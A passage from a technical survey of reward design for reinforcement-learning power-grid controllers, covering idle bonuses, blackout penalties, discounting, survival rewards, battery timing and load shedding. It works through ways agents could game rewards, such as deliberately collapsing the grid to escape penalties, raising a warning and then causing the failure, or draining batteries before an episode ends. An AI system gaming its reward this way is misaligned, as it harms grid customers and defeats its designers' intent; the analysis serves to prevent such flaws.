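The share of steps in which an agent does nothing is little help in telling a prudent agent from a degenerate one that never acts. Suppose a month of 8,064 steps contains 80 in which a line is above 95% of its limit. A prudent agent that acts in exactly those steps is idle 99% of the time, while the degenerate agent is idle 100% of the time.

The share of dangerous steps in which the agent acts is a much more informative measure, since it is 100% for the prudent agent and zero for the degenerate one. When calculating this share, an evaluator should exclude steps in which no available action would have helped.

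Hardly any published study reports the share of steps in which a trained agent chose to act, and there are correspondingly few documented cases of an agent collapsing into inaction during training. RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR plot how far agents move the grid from its original layout, and van der Sar and colleagues count the distinct layouts each agent uses, but none of the three reports how often agents acted.

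MARL2Grid-TR reports the result closest to a collapse into inaction. Cooperating agents trained with an adaptive penalty on lost demand and on splitting the grid tended to settle on a single change to one part of the network. In testing, they kept the grid running for 19% of the month, compared with 18% for doing nothing and 79% for the same agents trained without the penalty. This degenerate policy looks like failed training rather than specification gaming. The penalty applies to the events that end an episode, so a policy that keeps the grid running four times as long should score better under the penalised reward too.

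A policy that changes little can still do harm. On the 118-substation grid, the cooperating agents hardly altered the layout but survived for close to zero steps. A do-nothing agent lasted 29% of the week on that grid in the redispatch tests, so a few bad switches appear to have ended the episodes much sooner than doing nothing would have.

The overload term in the appendix of MARL2Grid-TR has the wrong sign for the penalty described in the text, so an overload would raise the reward. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the best agents kept wide line margins, but the same error in the code would have rewarded agents for overloading lines.

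### Paying an agent to do nothing

Some designers write a preference for inaction into the reward. The agent that won the 2023 competition received a bonus of 4 points for every step in which it did nothing, according to van der Sar and colleagues. The rest of its reward depended on ρ, the loading of the most heavily loaded line as a fraction of its limit:

2 − ρ if ρ is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise

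A blackout or an illegal action replaced the whole reward for that step with −10.

The bonus of 4 for doing nothing equals the full range of the rest of the reward, which runs from 2 on an empty grid to −2 when a line carries twice its limit. Doing nothing therefore scores at least as well as any action in the same step, unless a line exceeds twice its limit or the grid goes down. For example, if a line is at 110% and a switch would bring the maximum loading down to 90%, acting scores 1.1 and waiting scores 3.8.

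Only later rewards can justify the switch. If the overload persisted, the agent would receive 3.8 per step while waiting and 5.1 per step once the switch had cleared the overload, so the switch would make up for its initial loss by the third following step. In practice, the simulator would soon disconnect the overloaded line, which could bring down the grid and end the rewards. An agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore still act in an emergency. The winning entry also relied on a restricted list of switches and a conventional optimiser for redispatch, so its victory is weak evidence for the bonus.

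Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further. Their reward at each step has three parts:

- a large bonus for doing nothing, a much smaller one for a minimal action, and a penalty for any other action;
- a survival reward that grows with the logarithm of the time elapsed;
- a fixed penalty for each line above a loading threshold.

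The researchers tried several versions and concluded that a conservative policy kept the grid running longest, even under extreme conditions. They then tested the agent on a 14-substation grid with demand raised by 25%, between one and five lines already out of service, and an opponent that attacked at every step. Average survival stayed between 95 and 99 regardless of how many lines were out at the start. Without an agent, it fell from 70 with one line out to below 1 with five.

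A policy of pure inaction would have performed the same as the grid without an agent, so this agent learned to act despite the bonus. The result is still limited evidence about the reward. Peter and Korkali publish no run without the bonus, so its effect is unknown. The agent also did slightly better with five lines out than with one, which suggests that the test measures something other than the difficulty of the emergency.

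### Six rewards compared

Van der Sar and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether the reward matters. They trained PPO agents on the 14-substation grid with each of six rewards from earlier work and kept everything else the same. The table shows the average number of steps the agents survived in test episodes without attacks, over five training runs per reward.

| Main content of the reward | Trained without attacks | Trained with attacks |
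|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on all lines | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Spare capacity, plus 500 for finishing and −300 for a blackout | 89.1% | 44.9% |
| One point per step survived | 87.8% | 68.7% |
| Highest line loading, plus 500 for finishing and −300 for a blackout | 86.1% | 46.1% |
| Energy losses | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| Overloads and disconnected lines | 86.5% | 74.2% |

The researchers conclude that the choice of reward made very little difference, and the results in the first column support this. A reward of one point per step did as well as formulas that track every line. The six results lie within 5 percentage points of each other, whereas changing the activation threshold moved survival by 52 points. When the test episodes included attacks, all the agents survived between 4% and 6% of the time.

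The results for agents trained with attacks are harder to dismiss. They range from 45% to 74%, and the two rewards with lump sums for finishing and for a blackout had the lowest results. With five training runs per reward, chance could explain some of the difference, but a 29-point gap is large.

The experiment also has little bearing on inaction. A rule kept every agent idle until a line's load reached 95%, so the agents never had to learn from the reward when to leave the grid alone. None of the six rewards penalized switching or encouraged waiting, and none of the agents could redispatch. The comparison shows that several measures of grid health are interchangeable as rewards when a rule decides when to act, but it doesn't test what happens when actions cost money.

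### Reward engineering or architecture

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, argues that designers should build safety into the structure of the controller rather than keep refining rewards. A learned policy proposes either disconnecting a single line or doing nothing, and a separate module called a shield simulates the result one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit in the simulation, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

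Malik tested three agents on the 14-substation grid by forcing a line out of service. An ordinary PPO agent lasted 50 steps on average, and a PPO agent with a shield lasted 158. The full design, which adds a second layer of decision-making, survived all 200 steps the test allowed. Its shield intervened about once every four episodes, compared with about 24 times per episode for the simpler shielded agent.

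Malik reports no do-nothing baseline, which matters because an agent that nearly always did nothing would also trigger very few interventions. On the 14-substation grid in normal operation, the do-nothing agent of van der Sar and colleagues lasted about 1,700 steps on average, more than eight times the length of Malik's 200-step episodes. Malik's PPO agent averaged 164 steps in normal operation, so it may well have done worse than doing nothing. On a larger grid that none of the policies had trained on, every version survived the full 200 steps, including the plain PPO agent without a shield. The plain agent's peak line loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full design.

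When the shield blocks an action, it falls back on doing nothing, which is safe only if the grid would have been safe without intervention. With Malik's simpler shielded agent, for example, peak loading after a line outage averaged 114% of the limit, even though the shield was set at 98%.

Other work provides better evidence that architecture matters. In RL2Grid, the idle rule improved PPO's survival without any change to the reward. The second- and third-placed entries in the 2022 competition used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not beat its own brute-force search. Peter and Korkali, who designed their reward carefully, found that giving their agent's two policies different rewards improved results only slightly compared with tuning the training settings.

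One argument for continuing to work on rewards is that thresholds and shields only limit when an agent may act and which actions it may take. They don't determine whether relieving a line justifies 50 megawatts of redispatch, so someone has to build that trade-off into the reward or an optimiser. Thresholds and shields are also design choices that can be wrong in the same way as a penalty weight. In MARL2Grid-TR, for example, the idle rule cut the cooperating agents' survival to about 20%. Malik's policy still learned from a reward that penalised overloads and blackouts, and the study never varied that reward, so it doesn't compare better rewards with better architecture.

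The evidence favors the architectural side for switching on a small grid. Switching costs almost nothing, and a simple rule prevents most of the main mistake, which is acting too often. Redispatch differs because each action costs money and an agent can as easily do too little as too much. Settling the question for redispatch would require runs that vary only the cost weight and measure survival, the power redispatched, and the share of dangerous steps in which the agent acted. Marchesini and colleagues came close to this with RL2Grid's search over weights, but they published only the best-performing values.

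## Episode termination and blackout penalties

An agent that leaves an overload too long may cause a blackout, and the simulator then ends the episode. The agent receives no further rewards or penalties. Many grid reward functions subtract a penalty at every step for energy losses, redispatch or heavily loaded lines, so ending the episode early can raise the agent's total reward. To prevent this, the designer has to make the blackout penalty larger than the total penalties the agent would have received by continuing.

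### What ends an episode

Simulators detect a blackout in three main ways, and they also stop when time runs out.

- A load loses its supply. Lerousseau (2018), in *Design and implementation of an environment*, describes pypownet, the simulator behind RTE's first competition, which stops as soon as any load, such as a town, is cut off.
- Part of the grid separates from the rest, which engineers call islanding. Marchesini and colleagues end an episode for this and for unmet demand.
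- The power flow equations have no solution. These equations determine the voltages and flows that follow from each plant's output and each load's demand. If the lines would have to carry too much, no set of voltages satisfies them, which usually corresponds to a voltage collapse on a real grid. *Gym-ANM* uses only this test.
- The episode reaches its time limit, typically a week or a month of five-minute steps.

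Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) write in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* that Grid2Op ends an episode when the grid could no longer withstand the loss of any single component. This claim is probably wrong, because Marchesini and colleagues, who include Grid2Op's developer, list that kind of security as something future simulators should check.

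A blackout can follow an overload within minutes. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) describes a blackout on a grid of 14 substations with no agent acting. One line overloads and disconnects, and a second does the same two steps later. At the next step, two more disconnect at 312% and 174% of their limits, and part of the grid is cut off.

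These termination rules treat losing one town and losing the whole grid as the same event. They also depend on the numerical solver, which can fail to find a solution that exists. A simulator that ends the episode on any such failure records a blackout that would not have happened.

### When collapse scores better than carrying on

Suppose that every step costs the agent c, even if it runs the grid well. With a discount factor γ, running the grid for T more steps costs

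c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

A blackout now costs a single penalty B. Collapse is the better choice whenever B is smaller than that sum.

With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and a day of 288 five-minute steps, the discounted per-step penalties for keeping the grid running all day total about 94. If the blackout penalty is 50, the best-scoring policy is to cause a blackout immediately, and an agent that did so would be gaming its reward. The incentive disappears once fewer than 69 steps remain, because the remaining penalties then total less than 50. As T grows, the total approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so a blackout penalty of 100 removes the incentive for an episode of any length.

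Lerousseau's reward can favor an early blackout if the blackout penalty is too small. It subtracts the square of each line's loading, so every step scores below zero even on a healthy grid. In a worked example with four substations, a step in which nothing goes wrong scores −2.468. At that score per step and γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to be about 233 to make an immediate blackout score worse than surviving a one-day episode, and about 247 for an episode of any length. Lerousseau leaves the penalty's value open, and expects a switch that prevents the outage to score better than the outage "depending on the load cut subreward value".

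The required penalty also grows with the size of the grid. Lerousseau intended the simulator for a network with 186 lines. If each line carried 30% of its limit, the agent would lose about 17 in reward per step, and the penalty would have to be nearly 1,700. A penalty tuned on the small example would make collapse the best policy on the large grid.

After an outage, pypownet restores the grid and continues with the remaining time steps, which could remove the agent's incentive to cause a blackout. If the training algorithm treats the restored grid as a continuation of the episode, the penalties resume and the agent gains nothing from the collapse except a penalty-free return to the original layout. Most algorithms, however, treat a blackout as the end of the episode.

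The cost c also varies with the state of the grid. Suppose each step normally costs 1 but costs 3 during a two-hour peak. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of carrying on indefinitely from the start of the peak is about 143. A penalty of 100, which was enough when every step cost 1, makes collapse the better choice when the peak begins. A safe penalty has to exceed the highest discounted cost of carrying on that the agent will face, just as a linear overload penalty has to exceed the highest shadow price.

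An untrained agent needs an even larger blackout penalty. Suppose it redispatches poorly and loses 5 per step where a good policy would lose 1. Its expected future return is then −500, so a blackout with a penalty of 200 looks better. Training may push the agent towards blackouts and leave it there, although the good policy would score −100. This is a learning failure, since the good policy still has the highest return. Basing the blackout penalty on the worst possible step, instead of on a good policy's losses, prevents both problems.

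### Paying to postpone a blackout

Designers often discourage agents from ending episodes early by making the reward positive, with a bonus for each step survived, so that a grid collapse loses the agent its future rewards. But the bonus also gives the agent a reason to delay an unavoidable blackout, as long as the penalties for doing so are smaller than the bonus.

Suppose a fault is about to cause a blackout, and redispatch can delay it by an hour. If the agent earns 1 per step survived and redispatch costs 0.9 per step, the agent gains 0.1 per step by redispatching. An operator might make the same choice if the extra hour lets a crew repair the line. If nobody can repair it in time, redispatch only moves the blackout from four o'clock to five, when demand may be higher and more customers may lose power.

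A blackout penalty has a similar effect because of discounting. A blackout now costs B, and a blackout one step later costs c + γB. Waiting scores better whenever

c < (1 − γ)B

With a blackout penalty of B = 100 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent will give up as much as 1 unit of reward per step to delay the blackout. Raising B to 1,000 increases that limit to 10. In general, no single value of B prevents both early termination and this kind of delay, because any penalty large enough to stop the agent from ending the episode to escape a loss of c per step also makes it worth losing c per step to delay the blackout. A survival bonus of s per step raises the loss the agent will accept by s.

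### Blackouts too far away to matter

The discount factor also determines how far ahead of a blackout an agent can improve its score by acting to prevent it. A precaution that incurs a penalty p now and prevents a blackout k steps later improves the score only if p is less than the discounted blackout penalty, γᵏB.

The table shows this for five-minute steps. The penalty columns are based on a penalty of 1 per step, and the last two columns give the weight of a future blackout relative to an immediate one.

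| Discount factor | Penalty needed, one-day episode | Penalty needed, any length | Weight one hour ahead | Weight one day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 28% | Practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 54% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 94 | 100 | 89% | 5.5% |
| 0.995 | 153 | 200 | 94% | 24% |
| 0.999 | 250 | 1,000 | 99% | 75% |

A low discount factor makes it easy to deter an agent from ending episodes early, but it also leads the agent to give distant blackouts very little weight. Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 for RL2Grid and chose 0.9. Raising the penalty does not solve the problem at that value, because a blackout a day away would need a penalty of about 15 trillion to count as much as losing 1 unit of reward now.

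This short horizon is good enough for some emergencies. The cascade that Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues describe took three steps, and a blackout three steps ahead keeps 73% of its weight at γ = 0.9. The horizon works poorly for slow precautions, such as charging a battery overnight for the morning peak or starting early to adjust a plant that can only change its output gradually. The choice of 0.9 is weak evidence that distant blackouts don't matter, because it was selected in a search among agents with at most 48 hours of training, and a shorter horizon usually makes learning easier.

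Discount factors are comparable only when the time steps have the same length. *Gym-ANM* uses a discount factor of 0.995 with 15-minute steps, so the penalty for a blackout one day ahead keeps 62% of its weight.

### Gym-ANM's reward for collapse

*Gym-ANM* has the most carefully sized blackout penalty among these simulators. In its example task, an agent controls a wind farm, a solar plant and a battery on a network of six buses. The simulator clips the reward for an ordinary step so that it always lies between −100 and 100. A collapse brings a one-off reward of

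−100/(1 − γ) = −100/0.005 = −20,000

The worst possible step has a reward of −100, so the bound from the earlier derivation is 100/(1 − γ), which is the penalty the designers chose. However badly an agent runs the grid, it can never score worse by continuing than by letting the grid collapse. The scores are equal only if every later step is the worst possible. This guarantee holds only for the discount factor used in the formula, so the designers treat γ as part of the task. Training with γ = 0.999 and the same penalty would break the guarantee, because an endless run of worst steps would then total −100,000.

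The clip that makes the guarantee possible also weakens the ordinary penalties. With a weight of 1,000 on overloads and voltage violations, the reward reaches −100 once the measured violation reaches 0.1. Larger violations add no further penalty, so an agent that cannot bring the violation below 0.1 gains no immediate reward by reducing it. The agent will also postpone a blackout at any penalty below (1 − γ) × 20,000 = 100 per step, which is the largest penalty possible in one step. If it cannot prevent a collapse, it should therefore overload every line and curtail every wind turbine to delay the collapse by another 15 minutes.

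*Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper that reuses the task, replaces the simulator with a faster neural network, which can make the termination rule a source of error. The network returns an answer for any input, so it cannot detect when the power flow equations have no solution. The researchers therefore added a classifier that recognises collapse with about 99% accuracy. An agent could in principle learn to exploit the states that the classifier misses. The researchers guarded against this by testing the policy on the original simulator throughout training, where it scored about as well as an agent trained there directly.

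The same paper mentions clipping rewards to between −100 and 100 but gives no separate reward for collapse. If a collapse ended the episode with a reward of only −100, then at γ = 0.995 it would give a higher return than continuing whenever the average penalty per later step exceeded 0.5. The trained agent nevertheless kept the grid running, though it curtailed most of the available renewable power. The researchers think this may be its best balance between other losses and voltage penalties.

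### Charging for the energy not supplied

According to Serré and colleagues, the penalty for a blackout in the 2022 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network was the cost of all the electricity left to supply in the scenario, priced at the current market rate. Entrants were also charged for energy losses and for their own interventions.

If a grid serves 3,000 megawatts at a price of €50 per megawatt-hour, each five-minute step delivers 250 megawatt-hours, worth €12,500. Surviving one more step reduces the eventual blackout charge by that amount, so the agent gains from ending the episode early only if losses and interventions cost more than €12,500 per step. The designer doesn't have to estimate the episode's length or the cost of a good policy, because the charge is automatically larger for an earlier collapse.

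Serré and colleagues conclude that an agent that completes a scenario always outscores one that fails. This holds only while running the grid costs less than the market value of the electricity, which is a safe assumption in normal operation. But the market price probably understates the harm of a blackout, since a hospital or factory without power usually loses far more than the price of the energy. An agent that followed this pricing exactly would allow a blackout rather than spend €13,000 on a step in which the undelivered electricity would be worth €12,500.

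The competition used this charge to rank entries, and entrants designed their own training rewards. Grid2Op includes the competition's operating-cost score as a reward class, but its developers warn that it "must not serve as a reward". Lower scores are better, but a learning algorithm maximizes its reward, so an agent trained on this score would learn to run the grid as expensively as it could.

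### Grid2Op's ready-made rewards

Most of the rewards in Grid2Op that users can train on make survival profitable. The table describes four of them.

| Reward | While the grid runs | When the grid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | A fixed amount per step | 0 |
| Gameplay | Positive, or a smaller negative amount for breaking a rule | Negative |
| Economic | Positive, and higher when the grid runs more cheaply | No positive reward |
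| Episode duration | 0 | The share of the episode's steps survived |

The economic reward converts a cost into a positive number, which is equivalent to adding a survival bonus to each step. This removes the agent's incentive to end an episode early, but it also encourages the agent to postpone a blackout even at high cost. The larger the bonus is relative to the cost, the stronger this second incentive becomes.

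Another of these rewards makes a deliberate blackout attractive in theory. It trains an agent to warn operators before an opponent attacks a line if the grid will not survive the attack. By default, the agent receives −10 for a blackout within 12 steps of an attack if it gave no warning, and +2 if it did. If the grid survives the attack, the agent receives +1 if it gave no warning and −1 if it raised a false alarm. It also receives +1 for finishing the episode.

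The +2 is meant to reward accurate warnings that the grid will fail. But the agent also controls the grid, so it can raise a warning and then cause the failure itself. Suppose attacks come once a day and γ is 0.99. An agent that survives every attack without raising a warning earns a discounted return of about 1.1, because later attacks add little. An agent that raises a warning and then causes a blackout after the first attack earns 2. Surviving earns more only if attacks come more often than about once every six hours.

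There is no documented case of a trained agent collapsing the grid to avoid further penalties, and designers can easily prevent it. Grid2Op lets users add rewards together, and a flat reward of even 0.1 per step would add about 10 to the discounted return over a long run at γ = 0.99, enough to outweigh the gain from collapsing.

### Rewards that depend only on survival

Some designers drop operating costs and reward the agent only for keeping the grid running. This removes the most obvious incentive to let the grid collapse, but it can give the agent little to learn from.

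Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues first trained an agent with pypownet's default reward, which gave +1 for each step and −1 if the episode ended early. The agent controlled the 14-substation grid by rearranging substations, with 312 possible actions. After 5,000 training episodes, it could not run the grid for more than 50 steps, about four hours.

Every extra step added 1 to the reward, so the reward favoured survival over collapse. The agent had failed to learn, and the researchers gave three reasons: half of the actions duplicated the other half, the inputs were correlated and on very different scales, and the reward gave no information about line flows until the grid was lost.

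They then changed all three. The new reward adds up the spare capacity of the lines, measured against 95% of each limit, and multiplies any excess by α. Ending an episode early gives a reward of −100. With their discount factor of 0.95, the agent gains nothing by ending early as long as later steps average at least −5. A typical step earns a positive reward, which is comfortably above that threshold.

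After another 5,000 episodes with these changes, the agent lasted more than 200 steps in a few scenarios, though most still failed after about 100. Larger gains came from a training schedule with three levels:

1. Overloaded lines never disconnect, and α is 1.
2. Lines disconnect after 15 steps at more than twice their limit, and α is 5.
3. The normal rules apply, and α is 10.

The first level gives the agent long episodes in which it can experience the consequences of bad choices. Under the normal rules, a risky layout typically led to a collapse in fewer than five steps. After 30,000 episodes, the agent trained on this schedule completed 120 of 150 week-long test scenarios. An agent with the same reward but no schedule mostly failed within 500 steps.

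The researchers changed the actions and inputs along with the reward, so the experiment does not show how much the reward itself mattered. Van der Sar and colleagues' comparison of six rewards suggests that it mattered less than the actions and inputs, although their agents also had an idle rule.

Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues argue that their new reward has the same best policy as the old one but gives more informative feedback. This is true unless an agent can gain wider margins now by accepting a greater risk of collapse later. With a discount factor of 0.95, doing so could increase the agent's discounted return, because a blackout six hours away counts only 2.5% as much as an immediate one.

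### A survival reward that favours collapse

The baseline agent for the 2022 competition received even less feedback. Serré and colleagues gave it no reward until the end of an episode, when its reward was the share of the scenario's steps it had survived (the episode-duration reward in the table). Its training settings also seem to collect only 16 steps between updates, so in a week of 2,016 steps, 125 of the 126 updates would contain no reward.

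Discounting creates a further problem. Over a week-long scenario, an episode that ends at step t is worth

γᵗ × t/2,016

at the start. Serré and colleagues used γ = 0.999. Completing the week is then worth 0.133, while losing the grid at step 1,000 is worth 0.182. Up to that point, the growing share outpaces the discount. Afterwards each further step raises the final payment by less than 0.1%, and discounting removes 0.1%. The best-scoring policy is therefore to keep the grid running for about three and a half days and then bring it down.

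The results give no evidence that the agents learned this. The best one scored 26.80 on the competition's test scenarios, where doing nothing scores 0. The early endings that Serré and colleagues did see came from changing too many generators at once. The agents trained on the hardest week of the year, so they may rarely have lasted long enough for the incentive to matter. Expert rules also handled most situations in testing.

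If an agent is rewarded only when an episode ends, in proportion to the steps it survived, discounting can make an early blackout the best outcome. The discounted reward peaks after roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about eight hours for a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps. A week-long scenario has 2,016 steps, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.9995. A simpler fix is to give the agent a reward of 1/2,016 after each step it survives. The undiscounted total stays the same, and surviving another step always adds to the score.

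Grid2Op's version of the reward has another loophole. The simulator can skip forward through a scenario, and the reward counts the skipped steps as survived. A training set-up that skips almost to the end would give the agent a score close to 1 after it runs the grid for only a few steps.

### Batteries and the time limit

A time limit can distort an agent's behaviour even if the grid never fails, because nothing after the limit counts. For example, *Gym-ANM* penalises the net energy stored, so charging a battery lowers the reward and discharging it raises the reward. If a finite episode ends with energy still in the battery, the agent has been penalised for storing that energy and never gets the reward for discharging it. If a battery holds 10 megawatt-hours and loses 10% on discharge, emptying it just before the end adds 9 to the reward.

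The agent in *Gym-ANM* would find it hard to exploit the end of an episode. Its observations include the time of day but not the number of steps left, and training restarts the task only every 5,000 steps, or 52 days. The designers also define the task as one that continues forever. In RL2Grid, by contrast, agents receive the current step as an input, and some grids have batteries. An agent there could learn when the month ends and drain the batteries in the final hours to relieve the lines, leaving no charge for the next day.

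The 2022 competition had a similar gap. Its score penalized battery use, by default at 10 per megawatt-hour in Grid2Op's code, but the costs that Serré and colleagues list include no penalty for finishing with empty batteries. Designers can close the gap by rewarding the energy left at the end or by requiring the battery to finish at its initial level. They can also have the training algorithm treat the time limit as an interruption and add its estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

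Discounting also biases agents against storage well before the limit. With 90% efficiency in each direction, a megawatt-hour stored for 12 hours returns 0.81 megawatt-hours. With *Gym-ANM*'s discount factor, that return counts as only 0.64, so storage appears to lose nearly twice as much energy as it does.

### Evidence from trained agents

These papers describe incentives for early ending and last-minute discharging, and precautions against both, but none reports an agent that learned either behaviour. The agent in *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* kept its battery between 20% and 80% of capacity, its most efficient range.

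The SAC and TD3 redispatch agents in RL2Grid come closest to behaving like agents that have learned to end episodes early, since the 14-substation grid collapsed much sooner under their control than it does under a do-nothing agent. Marchesini and colleagues describe no separate blackout penalty in RL2Grid's reward, and redispatch costs can make a step's reward negative, so a quick collapse could score higher than a long run of expensive steps.

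Failed training is the more likely explanation. Doing nothing incurs no redispatch cost, and most lines on a working grid have spare capacity, which increases the reward. A do-nothing agent therefore probably earns a positive reward at most steps and would outscore an agent whose grid collapses early. Publishing the do-nothing agent's average reward per step would settle the question.

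## Load shedding after a fault

The blackouts described so far built up over minutes or hours, but a short circuit, which engineers call a fault, can bring a grid close to collapse within seconds. The quickest remedy is load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers. An agent trained to do this has to weigh the harm of cutting them off now against the risk of a collapse.

### Why the voltage can stay low

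A fault, such as a line touching the ground, draws a very large current and pulls down the voltage around it. Protective equipment usually clears the fault within about a tenth of a second by disconnecting the damaged line, and the voltage then recovers almost at once. On a hot day the voltage may recover more slowly, because the dip can stall the motors in household air conditioners. *Reactive Power and Load Transient* (Undrill, 2015) showed that a stalled motor does not restart and draws five times its normal current. Large numbers of stalled motors keep the voltage low for several seconds, until their overheating protection switches them off. This slow recovery is called fault-induced delayed voltage recovery.

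The *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022) from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes an example from August 1997. An aircraft accident caused faults on two 500-kilovolt lines in southern California. The voltage took about 15 seconds to recover, and protective equipment and customers' own controls disconnected about 3,500 megawatts of demand. Losing so much demand then made the voltage rise too high.

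Shedding too little load leaves the voltage low, which can trip power plants and lines and start a cascade, while shedding too much cuts off customers needlessly and can cause an overvoltage. Needless shedding is a concern because slow voltage recovery after a fault is common on distribution networks but generally does not threaten the transmission system, according to Berkeley Lab, which ran a research initiative on the problem.

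### The recovery standard

Most of the studies below use the same standard, from planning criteria for part of PJM's area. It sets a minimum voltage that rises with time after the fault clears.

| Time since the fault cleared | Minimum voltage, per unit |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 seconds | 0.7 |
| 0.33 to 0.5 seconds | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 0.9 |
| After 1.5 seconds | 0.95 |

This standard is strict. NERC lists an almost identical rule among those that planners use, but another on the list allows 20 seconds to reach 0.8, and a third allows five seconds to reach 0.9. NERC also warns that some criteria may have accidentally become too strict, because newer simulations model air conditioners better and show slower recoveries. An agent trained on the strict standard may shed load to prevent a delay that another planner would accept. In that case the problem is the standard, and no choice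 of weights would correct it.

Many utilities already use automatic relays that shed load when the local voltage stays low for too long. The relays react quickly but do not coordinate, so they may disconnect more customers than necessary.

### The standard reward

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with deep Q-learning (DQN) on a test grid of 39 buses. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent can shed 20% of the original load at each of three buses. The reward at each step is

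−1,000 if any voltage is below 0.95 more than 4 seconds after the fault clears, and otherwise

c₁ΣΔV − c₂ΣΔP − c₃u

- **ΔV** is how far a bus's voltage falls below the standard, as a negative number. It is zero for a bus that meets the standard.
- **ΔP** is the load shed at a bus in that step, per unit, that is, as a fraction of a fixed base power.
- **u** marks an invalid action, which mainly means shedding load at a bus that has none left.

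The researchers chose the weights c₁ = 260, c₂ = 150 and c₃ = 3 by hand. They simulated random actions to find a rough range for each weight, then trained agents on several combinations and kept the best. They do not publish results for the rejected combinations, so the paper gives no measure of how sensitive the agent is to the weights.

### How much load a voltage shortfall is worth

The paper does not state the base power for the load term. Its other experiment uses 100 megawatts, and if the same base applies here, each megawatt shed lowers the reward by 1.5. The table shows how much load shedding would incur the same penalty as some voltage shortfalls, ignoring discounting.

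| Event | Penalty | Equivalent load shed |
|---|---|---|
| One bus 0.05 below the standard for one step | 13 | 9 MW |
| One bus 0.05 below for one second | 130 | 87 MW |
| Three buses 0.1 below for one second | 780 | 520 MW |
| Any voltage below 0.95 in one step after the 4-second deadline | 1,000 | 667 MW |

In one of the published tests, the three controlled buses together serve about 403 megawatts, so shedding all of that load subtracts about 605 from the reward. The penalty is larger when three buses stay 0.1 below the standard for 0.8 seconds, so shedding everything would score best if it were the only way to prevent such a dip.

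In most cases a smaller cut would be enough. The agent should shed another block only if this reduces the voltage penalty by more than the penalty for shedding the block. The largest block is 40 megawatts and has a shedding penalty of 60, so it is worth shedding if this removes a shortfall of 0.05 at one bus for half a second. At these weights the agent should shed load readily.

The balance between the shedding and voltage penalties also depends on the time step. The reward penalizes each megawatt of shed load once, but penalizes low voltage at every step. If a designer halved the step to 0.05 seconds without changing the weights, the same voltage dip would justify shedding twice as much load.

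One published result casts doubt on the 100-megawatt assumption. In the test described above, the agent outscored a conventional optimiser by 277, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to the agent shedding 41 megawatts less. At 1.5 per megawatt, that difference accounts for only 61 of the 277. If it explained the whole gap, the charge would be 6.8 per megawatt, and shedding all the load would subtract about 2,740. Letting the voltage miss the deadline could then score better than shedding all the load. Without the base power, a reader cannot tell which of these policies scores higher.

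The large penalty also creates a loophole. It replaces the other reward terms, so the agent loses no extra reward for load it sheds in a step that triggers the penalty. An agent could in theory wait for the deadline to pass and then shed load without losing more reward. At 1.5 per megawatt, waiting would be worse for the agent, because one late step loses more reward than shedding everything on time. At 6.8, waiting might be better, although the agent would also accumulate voltage penalties in the meantime. The papers report no agent that did this.

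### The invalid-action penalty

The third term, a penalty of 3, applies when an agent orders a cut at a bus where it has already disconnected all the load. Such an order has no effect in the simulator, so without the penalty it would score the same as doing nothing. Training would then not discourage these orders, and the trained agent might keep sending them.

Such an agent would not be gaming its reward, because the extra orders earn no reward and disconnect nobody. None of the papers that use this term reports seeing the behaviour, so the term appears to be a precaution.

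In 2019 the penalty applied only to shedding at an empty bus while the grid was operating normally. *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to either condition alone, so it also covers needless shedding on a healthy grid. The extra penalty of 3 adds little there, because with a 100-megawatt base even the smallest block in the 2019 test already has a charge of 22.

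Shedding load on a healthy grid is the failure that matters more to customers, but the published results mostly don't cover it. The 2019 study used 960 test scenarios, of which 462 needed load shedding. It reports comparisons only for those 462, so it is unknown how often the agent shed load in the other 498, when it should have shed none.

### Agents compared with relays

The 2019 agent scored higher than the relays in 92% of the 462 scenarios that needed shedding. It beat the optimiser in 57% of scenarios when the optimiser had an accurate model of the air conditioners, and in 91% when two of the model's settings were off by 10%.

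In one scenario, after a fault of 0.1 seconds, the relays disconnected about 135 megawatts more load than the agent did, yet three seconds later the voltages under relay control were still below the standard. The agent shed less because it acted sooner.

The relays are a weak baseline for this reward, however. According to Huang and colleagues' 2020 paper, each relay sheds 20% of its load if the voltage stays below 0.7 for 0.33 seconds, another 20% if it stays below 0.8 for 0.5 seconds, and another 20% if it stays below 0.9 for 1.5 seconds. By the time any of these stages acts, the voltage has already violated the standard. At 0.85, for example, the relay waits 1.5 seconds, although the standard requires 0.9 after half a second. An agent that can act after 0.1 seconds has an advantage.

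The 2020 paper used a larger grid of 300 buses, let the agent shed load at 46 of them, and raised the late penalty from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but a larger grid needs a larger flat penalty, as it does for blackouts. The agent was trained with PARS, a method that tries random changes to the policy network and updates it using the changes that score best. It outscored the relays in 99% of 170 test faults and a PPO agent in 95%. PPO failed to restore the voltage in three cases, while the relays failed in more than half.

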